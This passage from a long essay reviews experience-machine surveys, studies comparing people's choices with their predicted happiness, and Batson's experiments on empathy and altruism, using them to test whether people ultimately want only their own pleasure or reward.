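Basil Smith, another philosopher, criticised De Brigard's experiments in 2011 for their small groups, their reliance on students and the lack of detail about how they were run. Smith also objected that people who leave the machine lose all their relationships, which makes the choice quite different from Nozick's. To study this, Smith surveyed a wider mix of people in two countries, using one version in which those who left would have to start afresh and another in which the outside world would contain copies of everyone they knew. In the first version, 71% chose to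 stay in the machine. Weijers, who thinks De Brigard was largely right, accepts that losing relationships may explain much of the reluctance to leave.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to design a choice in which neither option was more familiar than the other. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else, and about 55% chose the machine.

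Weijers reached this figure in three steps. Acceptance was 16 percentage points higher in a tidied-up version about the participant's own life than in Nozick's version. It rose another 12 points when the offer went to a stranger, and 12 more when the stranger had already lived half his life in a machine.

The 55% may still care about reality, according to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). They may think that a real life is better for Boris in one way, but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this idea, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. He gave it to 81 people online, and 73 (90%) chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box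 or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two lives, and that only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference. Buscicchi's thesis, *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021), raises a "freebie problem". If Boris loses no pleasure in reality, anyone with the slightest doubt that pleasure is all that matters should choose reality, just in case.

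The freebie problem is a good objection to using the 90% as evidence about well-being. It is a weaker objection to using the 90% as evidence about desire, because people don't usually hedge between theories when they decide what they want. Even a faint wish for a real life would be an exception to A. But Rowland's participants were judging what was best for someone else, and their answers can't show how much pleasure anyone would give up for reality.

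### Do people prefer the life they already have?

De Brigard attributes the refusals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives an everyday example of status quo bias. Experimenters rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and only about 10% swapped when offered the chance. Losing something tends to matter about twice as much to people as gaining something of equal value.

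Status quo bias can explain why people who would refuse to enter a machine might also refuse to leave one. It can also explain the final 12-point rise in Weijers's experiments, when Boris's past no longer made reality his status quo. In an earlier round in 2011, the same change raised acceptance from about 48% of 93 students to 60% of 124. On Weijers's evidence, then, removing the status quo changes about one answer in eight.

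This leaves many choices unexplained. More than half of De Brigard's first group said they would leave the only life they had known for one they knew nothing about. About 45% of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris, who had no single status quo to protect and had been much happier in the machine.

Status quo bias doesn't support A either. If De Brigard's students had wanted only pleasure, and had expected to enjoy being rich in Monaco, they would all have chosen to leave, but half chose to stay. Perhaps they doubted that they would be happy in Monaco, in which case they may still have wanted only pleasure. Or perhaps they couldn't bear to give up the people and projects they knew, even after learning that these weren't real. That attachment would be odd, but it wouldn't be a desire for pleasure. We can't tell which explanation is right because the survey didn't record how happy the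 students expected to be.

### Do people distrust the machine?

Some people refuse because they don't believe the machine would work. Weijers suspects that our experience of computers crashing affects our reactions even when the story rules out malfunctions. Someone who refuses for this reason might want only pleasure and expect to get more of it outside the machine.

Weijers found that 66 of 79 students refused Nozick's machine. Of those 66, 34% gave a reason that conflicted with the story, such as a worry that the machine would fail. Another 10% seemed to imagine something worse than the story described, and 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give. Eight students gave no informative reason. Even if none of these groups overlap, about 23 of the 79 students refused for some other reason.

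That is probably a low estimate, because Weijers counted students who called the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations, though unnaturalness is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. But people don't always know why they make a choice, and some of the 23 may have made up a reason afterwards.

Distrust of the machine is consistent with the greater popularity of the experience pill. It could also have influenced Rowland's participants. Rowland told them that the machine was extremely safe and wouldn't break, but even a faint suspicion would be enough to decide between two equally happy lives. Distrust doesn't explain why over half of De Brigard's first group chose to leave a machine that had worked perfectly all their lives.

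Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people accept the scenario as described. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found that among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had ignored some part of the scenario or added to it.

### The people left behind

One of the philosophers Löhr surveyed refused to enter the machine because "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Others mentioned dependents, or a girlfriend who would be sad. These answers are valuable evidence of what people want, although researchers who study well-being treat them as mistakes because Nozick told readers to set other people's needs aside. The machine could have given the first philosopher a delightful husband and son who would have seemed entirely real. Someone who refuses because the real husband and son would be left alone wants something for them, which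 the world-directed view allows.

A person who refused only to avoid feeling guilty would, by contrast, be protecting their own feelings. But nobody in the tank remembers leaving anyone, so pointing this out should change the person's mind, as with Herd's explanation of refusals. An experimenter could therefore separate the two motives by asking people how they expected to feel in the tank, correcting any mistakes, and repeating the offer.

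In another version of Weijers's 2018 experiment, another 101 participants imagined that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and were permanently out of reach. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68%. Concern for others may explain some of this rise, even though both groups were told to ignore how their choice would affect anyone else.

However, the change also made life outside lonelier, so the machine offered a bigger gain in pleasure. It may also have given people reason to suspect that the offer was good, since everyone they trusted had accepted it. The 32% who still refused would have had no family to look after and no friends for company, so neither duty nor the pleasure of old friendships explains their choice.

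Some people who changed their minds may have wanted their real friends for their own sake, even though the machine offered "enhanced versions" of them. In *Intuitive Biases*, Weijers calls it irrational to prefer a real family to an imitation that feels the same or better. That preference would be irrational for someone who cared only about experience, but whether people do is the question at issue.

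### The unpleasant thought of the tank

People may also refuse because the thought of floating in a tank repels them. This would be a case of claim B, that people choose whichever option is most pleasant to think about now. This reaction could explain why more people accept a pill. It could also explain why, in earlier surveys that Löhr mentions, some people who refused the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it, since the thought of a stranger in a tank is easier to bear. It explains less well why 45% wanted Boris to give up the machine, because he is also someone else.

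People's repulsion at the experience machine can't be used to defend the view that they value only the reward they expect, because someone acting on a feeling they already have isn't necessarily aiming at a future one. A hedonist could reply that people refuse in order to avoid further distress as they enter the tank. Nozick answered that a few moments of distress are nothing compared with a lifetime of bliss.

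People don't always accept a little pain now to avoid more later, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some avoid the dentist even though a short visit would save them a lot of pain. But 40 years in the machine would provide more than 230,000 waking hours of extra pleasure, and only an extraordinarily short-sighted person would give those up to avoid an unpleasant half-hour. People who avoid the dentist also tend to admit that they ought to go, and may be grateful to a friend who makes them, whereas someone who refuses the machine for their family's sake would be unlikely to thank a friend who forced them into it.

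Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* defends hedonism in another way, by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. This would make refusals a product of pleasure, as we would expect if past reward formed people's desires (claim C). But a woman who came to love real friendship through years of enjoying it still turns down a more enjoyable life when she refuses the machine. To defend claim A, a hedonist would have to add that she is unconsciously pursuing pleasure even then, and explain why this pursuit leads her away from the machine.

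### What imagined choices can show

Smith argues in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* that these surveys are almost worthless, because students filling in a form in class aren't in the emotional state of someone facing the real decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm people may judge better. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to find out what is good for people, but less convincing if it is to find out what they want. A calm student may sincerely reject the machine and still enter it after a bereavement, or accept it on paper and panic when the time comes to enter.

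A student who ticks "no" also gives up no pleasure by doing so, and may enjoy feeling like the sort of person who prefers the truth. The surveys therefore record what people say they would do, not actual sacrifices of pleasure for reality. These answers are some evidence of what people value, and stronger evidence when people can explain them without changing the scenario.

Participants read that they would be happier in the machine, but about a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer seem not to have accepted some part of the story. Their refusals would be stronger evidence against A if the same students had also said they expected to be happier inside.

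## Surveys comparing choice with predicted happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compared choice with expected happiness in more ordinary decisions than the experience machine. They described pairs of options to 2,699 people in the United States and asked most of them which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. If claim A is true, and people ultimately aim only at their own future pleasure or reward, the two answers should match except when people make mistakes.

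The surveys compare people's choices with their own predictions of how happy each option would make them, not with how they later feel. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, gives the reason: people often mispredict what will make them happy. A wrong prediction can explain why someone takes a job and is miserable in it, but not why they take it while expecting to be happier in a different one.

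### More sleep or more money

The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. The study used 13 choices, and each group faced some of them. All three groups had to choose between two jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The other paid $140,000, but its unusual hours allowed only about 6 hours of sleep.

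In the national survey, 92% picked the same job for both questions, 7% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, and 1% did the opposite. The corresponding figures for the two kinds of reversal were 12% and 1% in the waiting room, and 23% and 1% among the students. If people had been equally careless on both questions, the two kinds would have been about equally common.

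Across all the choices, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. That is a high figure, but it doesn't favour A, since people usually expect to be happier when they get what they want, whatever it is. The disagreements are more informative. These are some of the students' answers, leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness:

| Choice | Same answer to both questions | More common reversal | Opposite reversal |
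|---|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | Happier with the apple, chose the orange: 3% | 2% |
| Thanksgiving at home or saving the airfare | 83% | Happier at home, saved the money: 12% | 5% |
| A concert or a birthday | 78% | Happier at the concert, chose the birthday: 15% | 7% |
| A sociable college or a highly selective one | 75% | Happier at the sociable college, chose the selective one: 22% | 3% |
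| An interesting internship or a dull one that helps a career | 62% | Happier with the interesting one, chose the dull one: 35% | 3% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit question as a check, because they expected only enjoyment to matter there. The 5% of students who chose against their own predicted happiness on that question give a rough estimate of how often people answer by mistake. Such reversals were far more common in the choices that students had described as typical of the important decisions in their lives.

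Most of the choices that went against predicted happiness were not acts of kindness. In all seven choices between money and something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. For example, more students chose to save the fare when they expected to be happier spending Thanksgiving with their families than chose to go home when they expected to be happier with the money. Among patients surveyed in the waiting room, 7% chose a duty over a concert that they thought would make them happier, but 12% chose the concert although they expected to be happier doing their duty. Another choice was between an easier, better-paid life and a career whose influence would outlast the person. Only 2% of the patients and 8% of the students chose the lasting influence at the expense of their happiness, while 14% and 17% did the reverse. The birthday choice is the clearest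 case of people giving up some enjoyment to do what they might have thought was right.

### What people gave up happiness for

To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare each pair of options on 12 aspects of life, including their own happiness, health and social status, and their family's happiness. They estimated how strongly each aspect was associated with choice when the other 11 stayed the same. If A is true and the happiness question measures pleasure, only the student's own happiness should be associated with choice in this analysis.

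Students' own predicted happiness mattered most. When it rose by one point on a seven-point scale, their preference for an option rose by 0.46 points on a six-point scale. The next most important aspects were a sense of purpose (0.12), control over one's life and the family's happiness (0.08 each), and social status (0.06). All four effects were statistically significant, but they did little to improve predictions of what students would choose. Own happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and all 12 aspects together accounted for 41%.

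That average combines minor and important decisions, which differed greatly. In the choice between internships, the figure for own happiness fell to 0.27, while the family's happiness reached 0.21, purpose 0.17 and status 0.16. The family's happiness therefore counted for almost as much as the student's own. When asked to explain their reversals, many students mentioned a trade-off with the happiness of family and friends, and many others mentioned goals such as long-term career success.

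### Could the reversals be mistakes?

A noisy questionnaire can show reversals where none exist. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer a job and expect to be happier in it, but they find it harder to judge happiness than to say what they would choose. More of them will then give the wrong answer about happiness, which pulls that result towards 50% and makes the answers to the two questions seem to differ. If this explained the reversals, the happiness answers should be closer to an even split in every scenario. In the waiting room, they were closer in two scenarios, but the answers about choice were closer in three others.

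Noise can also make the other aspects look more important than they are. If students report their expected happiness inaccurately, their ratings of purpose, for example, may capture some of the happiness that the first rating missed. To correct for this, Benjamin and colleagues gave 230 students the same survey twice, weeks or months apart, and used the differences to estimate the noise. They then added artificial noise to the data, observed how the results changed, and used this to estimate what the results would be without noise. The figure for own happiness rose from 0.46 to 0.59, but the figure for the family's happiness also rose, from 0.08 to 0.11, and those for purpose, control and status rose slightly.

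People may also answer two similar questions differently just because they were asked both in a row. To check this, each person answered only one of the questions in some versions of the survey. The average gap between choice and predicted happiness shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so about a third of the original gap may come from asking both questions.

Most people also had a clear preference between the options, since they tended to answer "definitely" or "probably". Only 7% of the students said that a reversal they had made was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret one. Some of those who expected regret may have wanted happiness and known that they were pursuing it badly, or they may only have expected to miss what they had given up.

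### Medical students choosing a hospital

All these choices were hypothetical, like those about the experience machine, but the next study looked at a real decision. New doctors in the United States train for three to seven years in a hospital programme called a residency. Medical students rank the programmes that have interviewed them, the programmes rank the students, and a computer matches the two. The matching procedure gives students almost no reason to misstate their order of preference.

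In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin (2014) reports a survey of 561 students, taken just after the deadline for ranking programmes, when they could no longer change their rankings but didn't yet know where they would go. The students listed their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 on how happy they expected to be there, how satisfied with life they expected to be, and nine other aspects. Those with a partner rated how desirable each programme was for the partner.

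In 21% of the comparisons between two programmes, a student had ranked one higher despite expecting to be less happy there. The study's estimates also show what the students were trading. Take two programmes that are equal in every measured respect except one, in which the first leads by 20 points. The chances that the first comes out ahead are then:

| The first programme leads in | Ranked higher by the student | Expected to be happier there | Expected to be more satisfied with life there | Expected to be happier over a lifetime |
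|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 62% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Desirability for the partner | 63% | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 63% | 63% |

Students therefore gave their partner's wishes real weight while expecting to gain almost no happiness from doing so. Students who worried that an unhappy partner would make for an unhappy home should have forecast less happiness for themselves, but their estimates hardly changed.

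The last column covers predicted happiness over a lifetime, because students might accept an unhappy residency for the sake of a happier career. Students also forecast their happiness in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it and in retirement. The researchers combined these forecasts with the one for the residency, using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. Even with these weights, predicted lifetime happiness could not account for the importance that students gave to prestige or to their partners.

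About 18% of the students invited completed the survey, and they may not be typical. Of these, 17% said that the ranking they submitted wasn't their "true preference order", in many cases because of location or what their family wanted. A student who resents moving for a spouse may not be acting out of love. But the results stayed much the same when these students were excluded. People also tend to rate whatever they have just chosen more highly, so the true gap between choice and expected happiness may be wider than the survey found.

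### Is happiness in a survey the same as pleasure?

Students answering a question about happiness may think of something narrower than pleasure, such as cheerfulness, and might not count the thrill of getting into a famous hospital. If so, they could still have been seeking the most pleasure overall.

In the Denver waiting room, reversals fell from 17% to 11% when the question was about satisfaction with life instead of happiness. For a related reason, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave up the idea that people maximise happiness. He said in a 2018 interview, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, that people want "to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives". But the medical students' forecasts of satisfaction also gave far too little weight to prestige and partners. Combining happiness, satisfaction and a rating of how close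 their life would be to the best possible one did little better. A hedonist can always propose a broader measure, but one that included everything people care about would match their choices by definition, so the match would not be evidence for hedonism.

In some ways the survey questions are too broad, because people may think of others as well as themselves when they answer. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked each of about 3,000 people one of eight questions about their well-being, and then what they had been thinking of as they answered. Of those who got the standard happiness question, 75% had given at least some weight to a larger group than themselves. On a scale from 0 (only my own situation) to 100 (only the larger group's), their average was just under 30. Careless use of the slider would inflate that figure, and the questions were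 about people's present lives, not forecasts. But if people also think of their families when they forecast their own happiness, their forecasts already include some concern for their families. Comparing choice with predicted happiness would then miss some cases in which people put their families before their own pleasure.

None of these surveys can test the version of A about the reward signal, because people's forecasts of happiness may not match the signal their brains expect.

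### Do people choose by rules of thumb?

The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee explains reversals differently. As Benjamin and colleagues describe Hsee's account, people making a choice give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to factors that seem rational, such as the size of a payment or anything else with a number attached. A shopper might buy the more powerful of two sound systems while expecting to enjoy the other more. Hsee regards such choices as mistakes.

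This fits the reversals towards money very well. It also fits an experiment with 66 students that Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin published in 1991. The students tended to choose a higher salary even when their colleagues earned more, but to say they would be happier with a lower salary that was more than their colleagues earned. The rule "take the better-paid job" usually serves people well, and someone who ultimately wants only pleasure might follow it out of habit. Such reversals are therefore weak evidence against A.

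Hsee's account fits the other reversals less well. A partner's wishes aren't expressed as a number, and the medical students had months to notice if a rule of thumb was leading them away from what they wanted. People who choose against their own forecasts by mistake should be glad to have the mistake pointed out, but few of the Cornell students thought they had made one. This evidence is not conclusive, because people like to defend their choices. A better test would show people each reversal and let them change either answer.

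### Status, control and other people

Choosing status or control over happiness counts against A but not against egoism, because the person is still looking after themselves. It also gives the world-directed view some support, since being respected is a fact about the world and people can feel respected when they aren't. But respondents didn't have to choose between having status and only feeling that they had it.

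The findings about families and partners are more useful, and the group's latest study adds much more to them. In *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online made over a million choices between small changes to 126 aspects of life. A person might choose between raising "the happiness of your family" by four points out of 100 and raising some other aspect by five, with everything else unchanged. The main estimates come from 896 people.

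Family, money and health ranked highest. For parents, one more point of their children's health was worth as much as 67 points of an average aspect, while one more point of satisfaction with their own life was worth only about two. A parent would therefore give up roughly 33 points of life satisfaction for one point of their child's health.

In principle, this is strong evidence against A. If everything else stays the same, including the parent's own happiness, a child's better health brings the parent no extra pleasure, so a parent who wanted only pleasure would not value it. But hardly anyone can imagine a sick child without also imagining their own misery, so some of the 67 points probably reflect the parent's own feelings. Parents may also have answered as they thought good parents should. The researchers used other questions to measure the pressure to answer this way and found that it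 explained about 15% of the differences between aspects.

Concern for people outside the family ranked low, with helping others in general and global public goods both in the lowest tenth. Signals of status were also in the lowest tenth, which is surprising because status helped to explain the choices of the Cornell and medical students. People may care about status more than they admit, or they may want only a little more of it than they have.

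### Do people help because they overrate the reward?

A defender of A can explain kindness by saying that people overestimate how good helping others will feel, or how bad they would feel if they refused. This is a more specific version of Herd's idea that people pursue reward badly. Wrong forecasts can't explain the reversals, but they could still explain the many cases in which people help and do expect to enjoy it.

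People do make roughly this kind of mistake when they predict their happiness. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people overestimate how strongly events will affect them and for how long, an error known as the impact bias. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked young academics how they would feel in the years after a tenure decision. They expected to be much less happy if they were denied tenure, yet academics who had been denied it were not significantly less happy than those who had received it. In 2003, Gilbert, Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn found the same error among college students assigned by lottery to better or worse housing. The students also underestimated the importance of the quality of their social life, which, according to Benjamin, had more to do with how happy they were than with how happy they had expected to be.

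Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the impact bias is an artefact. People predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers often ask them later how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking of the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that much other evidence supports the bias. Neither argument relies on studies of helping, in which people seem to underestimate the effect on their feelings.

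In *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness* (2008), Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people either $5 or $20 in the morning. They told everyone to spend it by the end of the afternoon, some on themselves and others on someone else. That evening, those who had spent it on someone else were happier, and the amount made no difference. The researchers then described the experiment to 109 other students, and 63% predicted that people would be happier spending the money on themselves.

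Larger studies have partly confirmed that giving feels good. Aknin and colleagues published three in 2020, with methods fixed in advance. In the first, 712 students bought something for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier. In the second, 1,950 adults remembered spending money on themselves or on somebody else, and there was no clear difference in happiness. The third repeated the second with 5,199 participants and changes to keep their attention, and those who remembered spending on somebody else were slightly happier. None of the three repeated the part of the original work in which students made predictions, so there is less evidence that people underrate the pleasure of giving than that the pleasure exists.

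Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley found a related error, in which givers misjudge the recipient's pleasure rather than their own. In one experiment from *A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way* (2022), 84 people took part at a skating rink in Chicago on cold weekends. Those who gave away a cup of hot chocolate guessed how the stranger who received it would feel, on a scale from −5 (much worse than normal) to 5 (much better). Their average guess was 2.7, and the strangers' average answer was 3.5. If people give in order to enjoy someone else's delight, those who expect too little delight will also expect too little enjoyment for themselves.

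### From hot chocolate to large sacrifices

If people underrate the reward of giving, reward-seekers should give too little. Suppose anyone would get 6 units of pleasure from giving away $20 and 5 from keeping it. Reward-seekers who knew this would all give. Now suppose their forecasts for giving range from 2 to 8, with an average of 4. Only those who expect more than 5 will give, so fewer people will give than if everyone had forecast correctly, even though the givers who expect 7 or 8 overrate the reward.

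However, if a large sacrifice brings the helper 6 units of pleasure but takes away 20, only a reward-seeker who has badly mispredicted the outcome will make it. People usually underrate the reward of helping, which makes such errors rarer, but they can still happen. The experiments with small gifts are therefore good evidence against misprediction as a general explanation of kindness, but weak evidence about people who make unusually large sacrifices.

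The impact bias may even support the misprediction account here. A woman who gives up her job to nurse her father may not expect to enjoy it, but she may be sure that she would always feel guilty if she put him in a home. Gilbert and Wilson's work suggests that the guilt would fade sooner than she thinks. So she could have made the sacrifice even if she wanted only to feel as good as possible, because she overestimated how bad she would feel if she refused.

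Experience should correct some of her errors. Suppose she expected nursing to bring 10 units of reward a week and it brings 2. The learning rule for the coffee-maker, with the same learning rate of 0.1 and ignoring later rewards, would lower her estimate to about 3 within 20 weeks. So people who care for someone for years are probably not doing it because they still overestimate how rewarding it is. But she never puts her father in the home, so she never learns how guilty she would have felt, and that part of her forecast can stay wrong for as long as he lives. To test whether a mistaken forecast of guilt explains her choice, someone would have to tell her how people who made the other choice felt, check that she believed it, and see whether she still wanted to nurse him.

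## Experiments on helping and giving

Experiments let researchers change what a helper stands to gain, rather than only ask people what they expect to feel, as in a survey. In the decade before 1991, the social psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues ran more than 20 such experiments to find out whether people ever help someone for that person's own sake.

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that empathic concern creates an ultimate desire to help the person in need. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) describes empathic concern as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need". Batson distinguishes this emotion, which includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness, from personal distress, the anxious and upset feeling that someone else's suffering can also cause. If the hypothesis is true, claim A, that people ultimately aim only at their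 own future pleasure or reward, is false.

### How to find out what a helper wants

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the method with a story about two colleagues. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime her father gives her two concert tickets. If she then walks past Frank to invite John, Frank can infer that she was attentive because she wanted to go to a concert.

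In each experiment, the researchers pick a selfish benefit that might motivate helping and let some participants get it without helping. Empathic people who want only that benefit should then help less. If they help just as much, they must want something else, though it could be another selfish benefit. The method works by elimination, so its conclusions depend on how complete the list of selfish benefits is.

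### Elaine and the electric shocks

The best-known experiment appears in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In it, 44 female students each watched a young woman, Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actor on videotape. After she reacted badly to the first shocks, the experimenter asked the student whether she would take the rest in Elaine's place.

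The suspected benefit was relief from the discomfort of watching. For half the students escape was easy, because they could stop watching after the first two of ten rounds even if they didn't help. The others had to keep watching if they refused. To vary empathy, the researchers led half of each group to believe that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and the other half to believe that they were very different. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

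| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Easy escape reduced helping only among the students with low empathy. If everyone had helped only to end their own discomfort, it should have reduced helping among the students with high empathy too.

Each percentage is based on just 11 women. The 18% represents two women, and the two high-empathy figures differ by one woman. With 11 people, a result of 91% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 60% to almost 100%. But a second experiment with 48 women, which varied empathy differently, produced a similar pattern. Among women feeling mainly distress, 33% helped when escape was easy and 75% when it was hard. Among those feeling mainly empathy, 83% helped when escape was easy and 58% when it was hard. By 1991, more than half a dozen experiments had used this design, and Batson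 and Shaw report that the results consistently fitted the hypothesis.

When Batson's group described the shocks as clearly painful in a 1983 experiment, even people who reported mostly empathy tended to leave if they could. This result doesn't support A, because these people may have cared about the victim but cared more about avoiding the pain. It suggests, though, that empathy for a stranger is easily outweighed.

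The more serious difficulty is that someone who leaves the room will still remember what she saw. A student who felt for Elaine might take the shocks because she expects to be miserable all evening if she leaves. In 2009 Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget about the person in need. Those with high empathy still helped. This is close to the case of the dog and the two buttons, in which pressing either button erased your memory. But the participants may not have fully believed that they would forget, and a hedonist could say that a little expected misery was enough to make them help.

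### Blame and guilt

The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville argued that there is no merit in saving a baby about to fall into a fire, because the rescuer is only sparing himself the suffering he would feel if he let it fall. In the modern version of this argument, people learn as they grow up that it is especially shameful to feel sorry for someone and then do nothing, so empathy makes them help more in order to avoid that shame.

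Refusing to help can also make others think badly of you. Archer, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1981) found that participants helped more only when the experimenter knew how strongly they had reacted, and only if they had an empathic disposition. In reply, Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) gave female students the chance to befriend a lonely young woman, and led some of them to believe that nobody would ever know if they refused. In two studies, empathy increased helping even among these students.

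Guilt is harder to remove, because it stays with people. In three experiments that Batson and Shaw describe, Batson's group tried to weaken it by giving participants a good excuse not to help.

In the first experiment, participants could pledge time to help a young woman, on a form that showed how seven other people had responded. Some saw that five had agreed, and others that only two had. Refusing should feel more excusable when only two had agreed, and people with low empathy did help less in that case, while people with high empathy helped about as much in both.

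In the second, participants chose how to divide their effort between two tasks. One earned them tickets in a raffle for $30, and the other spared someone electric shocks. One task used numbers and the other letters, and the excuse was that most people preferred whichever kind earned the tickets. A participant who worked for the tickets could therefore tell herself that she just liked numbers. Again, the excuse didn't stop people with high empathy from helping.

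In the third experiment, participants could offer to take another person's shocks, but had to pass a test first. The researchers told some of them that most students passed and others that most failed. When the test is known to be hard, someone who wants only a clear conscience can volunteer, make little effort, and fail without being blamed. People with low empathy did worse on the test when they believed it was hard, while people with high empathy did better, as we would expect if they wanted to take the victim's place.

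In a related study, participants named the ink colours of printed words while deciding whether to help an orphaned student. People are slower to name the colour of a word connected with something on their minds. Participants with high empathy who helped were slower on words about the student's situation, such as "loss" and "adopt", but not on words such as "guilt", "shame", "proud" and "praise". This evidence is indirect, since a goal needn't be in someone's thoughts when they act on it.

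These results make guilt an unlikely explanation for most of the helping, but they don't rule it out. An excuse that satisfies most people might not satisfy the most tender-hearted, who are also the most likely to feel empathy. Researchers could check this more directly by asking people how guilty they expected to feel with and without the excuse. Even a perfect excuse removes only guilt. Someone who fails an impossible test may not blame herself but still be miserable because the other person is in pain. If she tried hard on the test to avoid that misery, A could still be true of her.

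### Joy at the result

Helpers might also be looking forward to the pride of having helped. If so, they should be disappointed when somebody else helps first. Batson's group led people to expect that they could save someone from electric shocks without giving anything up. Some then learned that they wouldn't get the chance, and some that the shocks had been cancelled by luck. Among people with high empathy, mood improved more when the victim escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped, than when the victim was still going to receive them.

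So these people weren't hoping to be the one who rescued the victim. But they felt better once the victim was safe, and perhaps that feeling was their goal. Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed this in 1989. In their account, an empathic person "helps in order to be happy", by sharing the relief of the person they help. This version of A matters most here because it can explain why a parent wants a child to be safe no matter who rescues them.

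If Smith and colleagues' joy account is right, empathic people should lose interest in helping when they won't hear how things turned out. Batson's group tested this in the first of three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). Participants could help a young woman in need, and only some expected news of her progress. The results didn't fit the joy account, because people with high empathy helped even without the promise of good news.

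In the other two experiments, participants could choose to receive an update on a needy person. The researchers first told them that the chance of an improvement was 20%, 50% or 80%. Suppose good news would bring 10 units of pleasure and bad news 10 units of displeasure. The update would then bring an average of −6 units of pleasure at 20%, 0 at 50% and 6 at 80%, so people looking for shared joy should avoid it at 20% and want it at 80%. The choices of people with high empathy didn't follow this pattern. This is evidence against joy as their motive, but it doesn't show that their motive was altruistic, because they could have been curious.

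The first experiment also has a gap, because someone who helps and hears nothing more can still believe that she made a difference and enjoy that belief. The lack of news only makes the reward less certain. To remove it, an experimenter would have to convince people that after helping they would think they had failed, as with the button that makes the dog happy but makes you believe it is sad. No experiment in Batson's programme did this.

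### A pill that fixes your mood

Robert Cialdini, another social psychologist, thought that Batson had overlooked ordinary sadness. In his view, hearing about someone's misfortune makes people sad, and they help because they know a good deed will cheer them up. If something else cheers them up first, they should have less reason to help. In the first of two experiments that Cialdini and colleagues published in 1987, some participants received unexpected money or praise before they had the chance to help. This seemed to remove the extra helping that empathy usually produces.

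The second experiment comes unusually close to testing A. Participants took what they thought was a memory drug. The researchers told some of them that it would also keep their mood from changing for about the next half hour. If people help to improve their mood, these participants would have no reason to help. Participants with high empathy did help less when they believed that their mood could not change, as Cialdini had predicted.

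Later experiments mostly contradicted Cialdini's explanation. David Schroeder, John Dovidio and colleagues repeated the drug experiment in 1988 and found little support for it. In 1989, Batson's group told some participants that they were about to watch a film that would lift their spirits, so they didn't need to help anyone to feel better. Those with high empathy were still very willing to help. The talk of money and drugs in Cialdini's experiments may also have distracted people from the person in need.

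Dovidio, Judith Allen and Schroeder ran a neater test in 1990. They made participants feel empathy for a student because of one of her problems, then offered some of them the chance to help with that problem and others with a different one. Helping with either problem should relieve sadness, but empathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused it. This makes sense if participants wanted that problem solved.

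The drug's supposed effect was temporary, and none of these studies fully solved this problem. Participants could still expect to feel proud or guilty an hour later. So even if every empathic participant who believed their mood was frozen had helped, a hedonist could have argued that they helped because of how they expected to feel that evening.

### Is the other person part of oneself?

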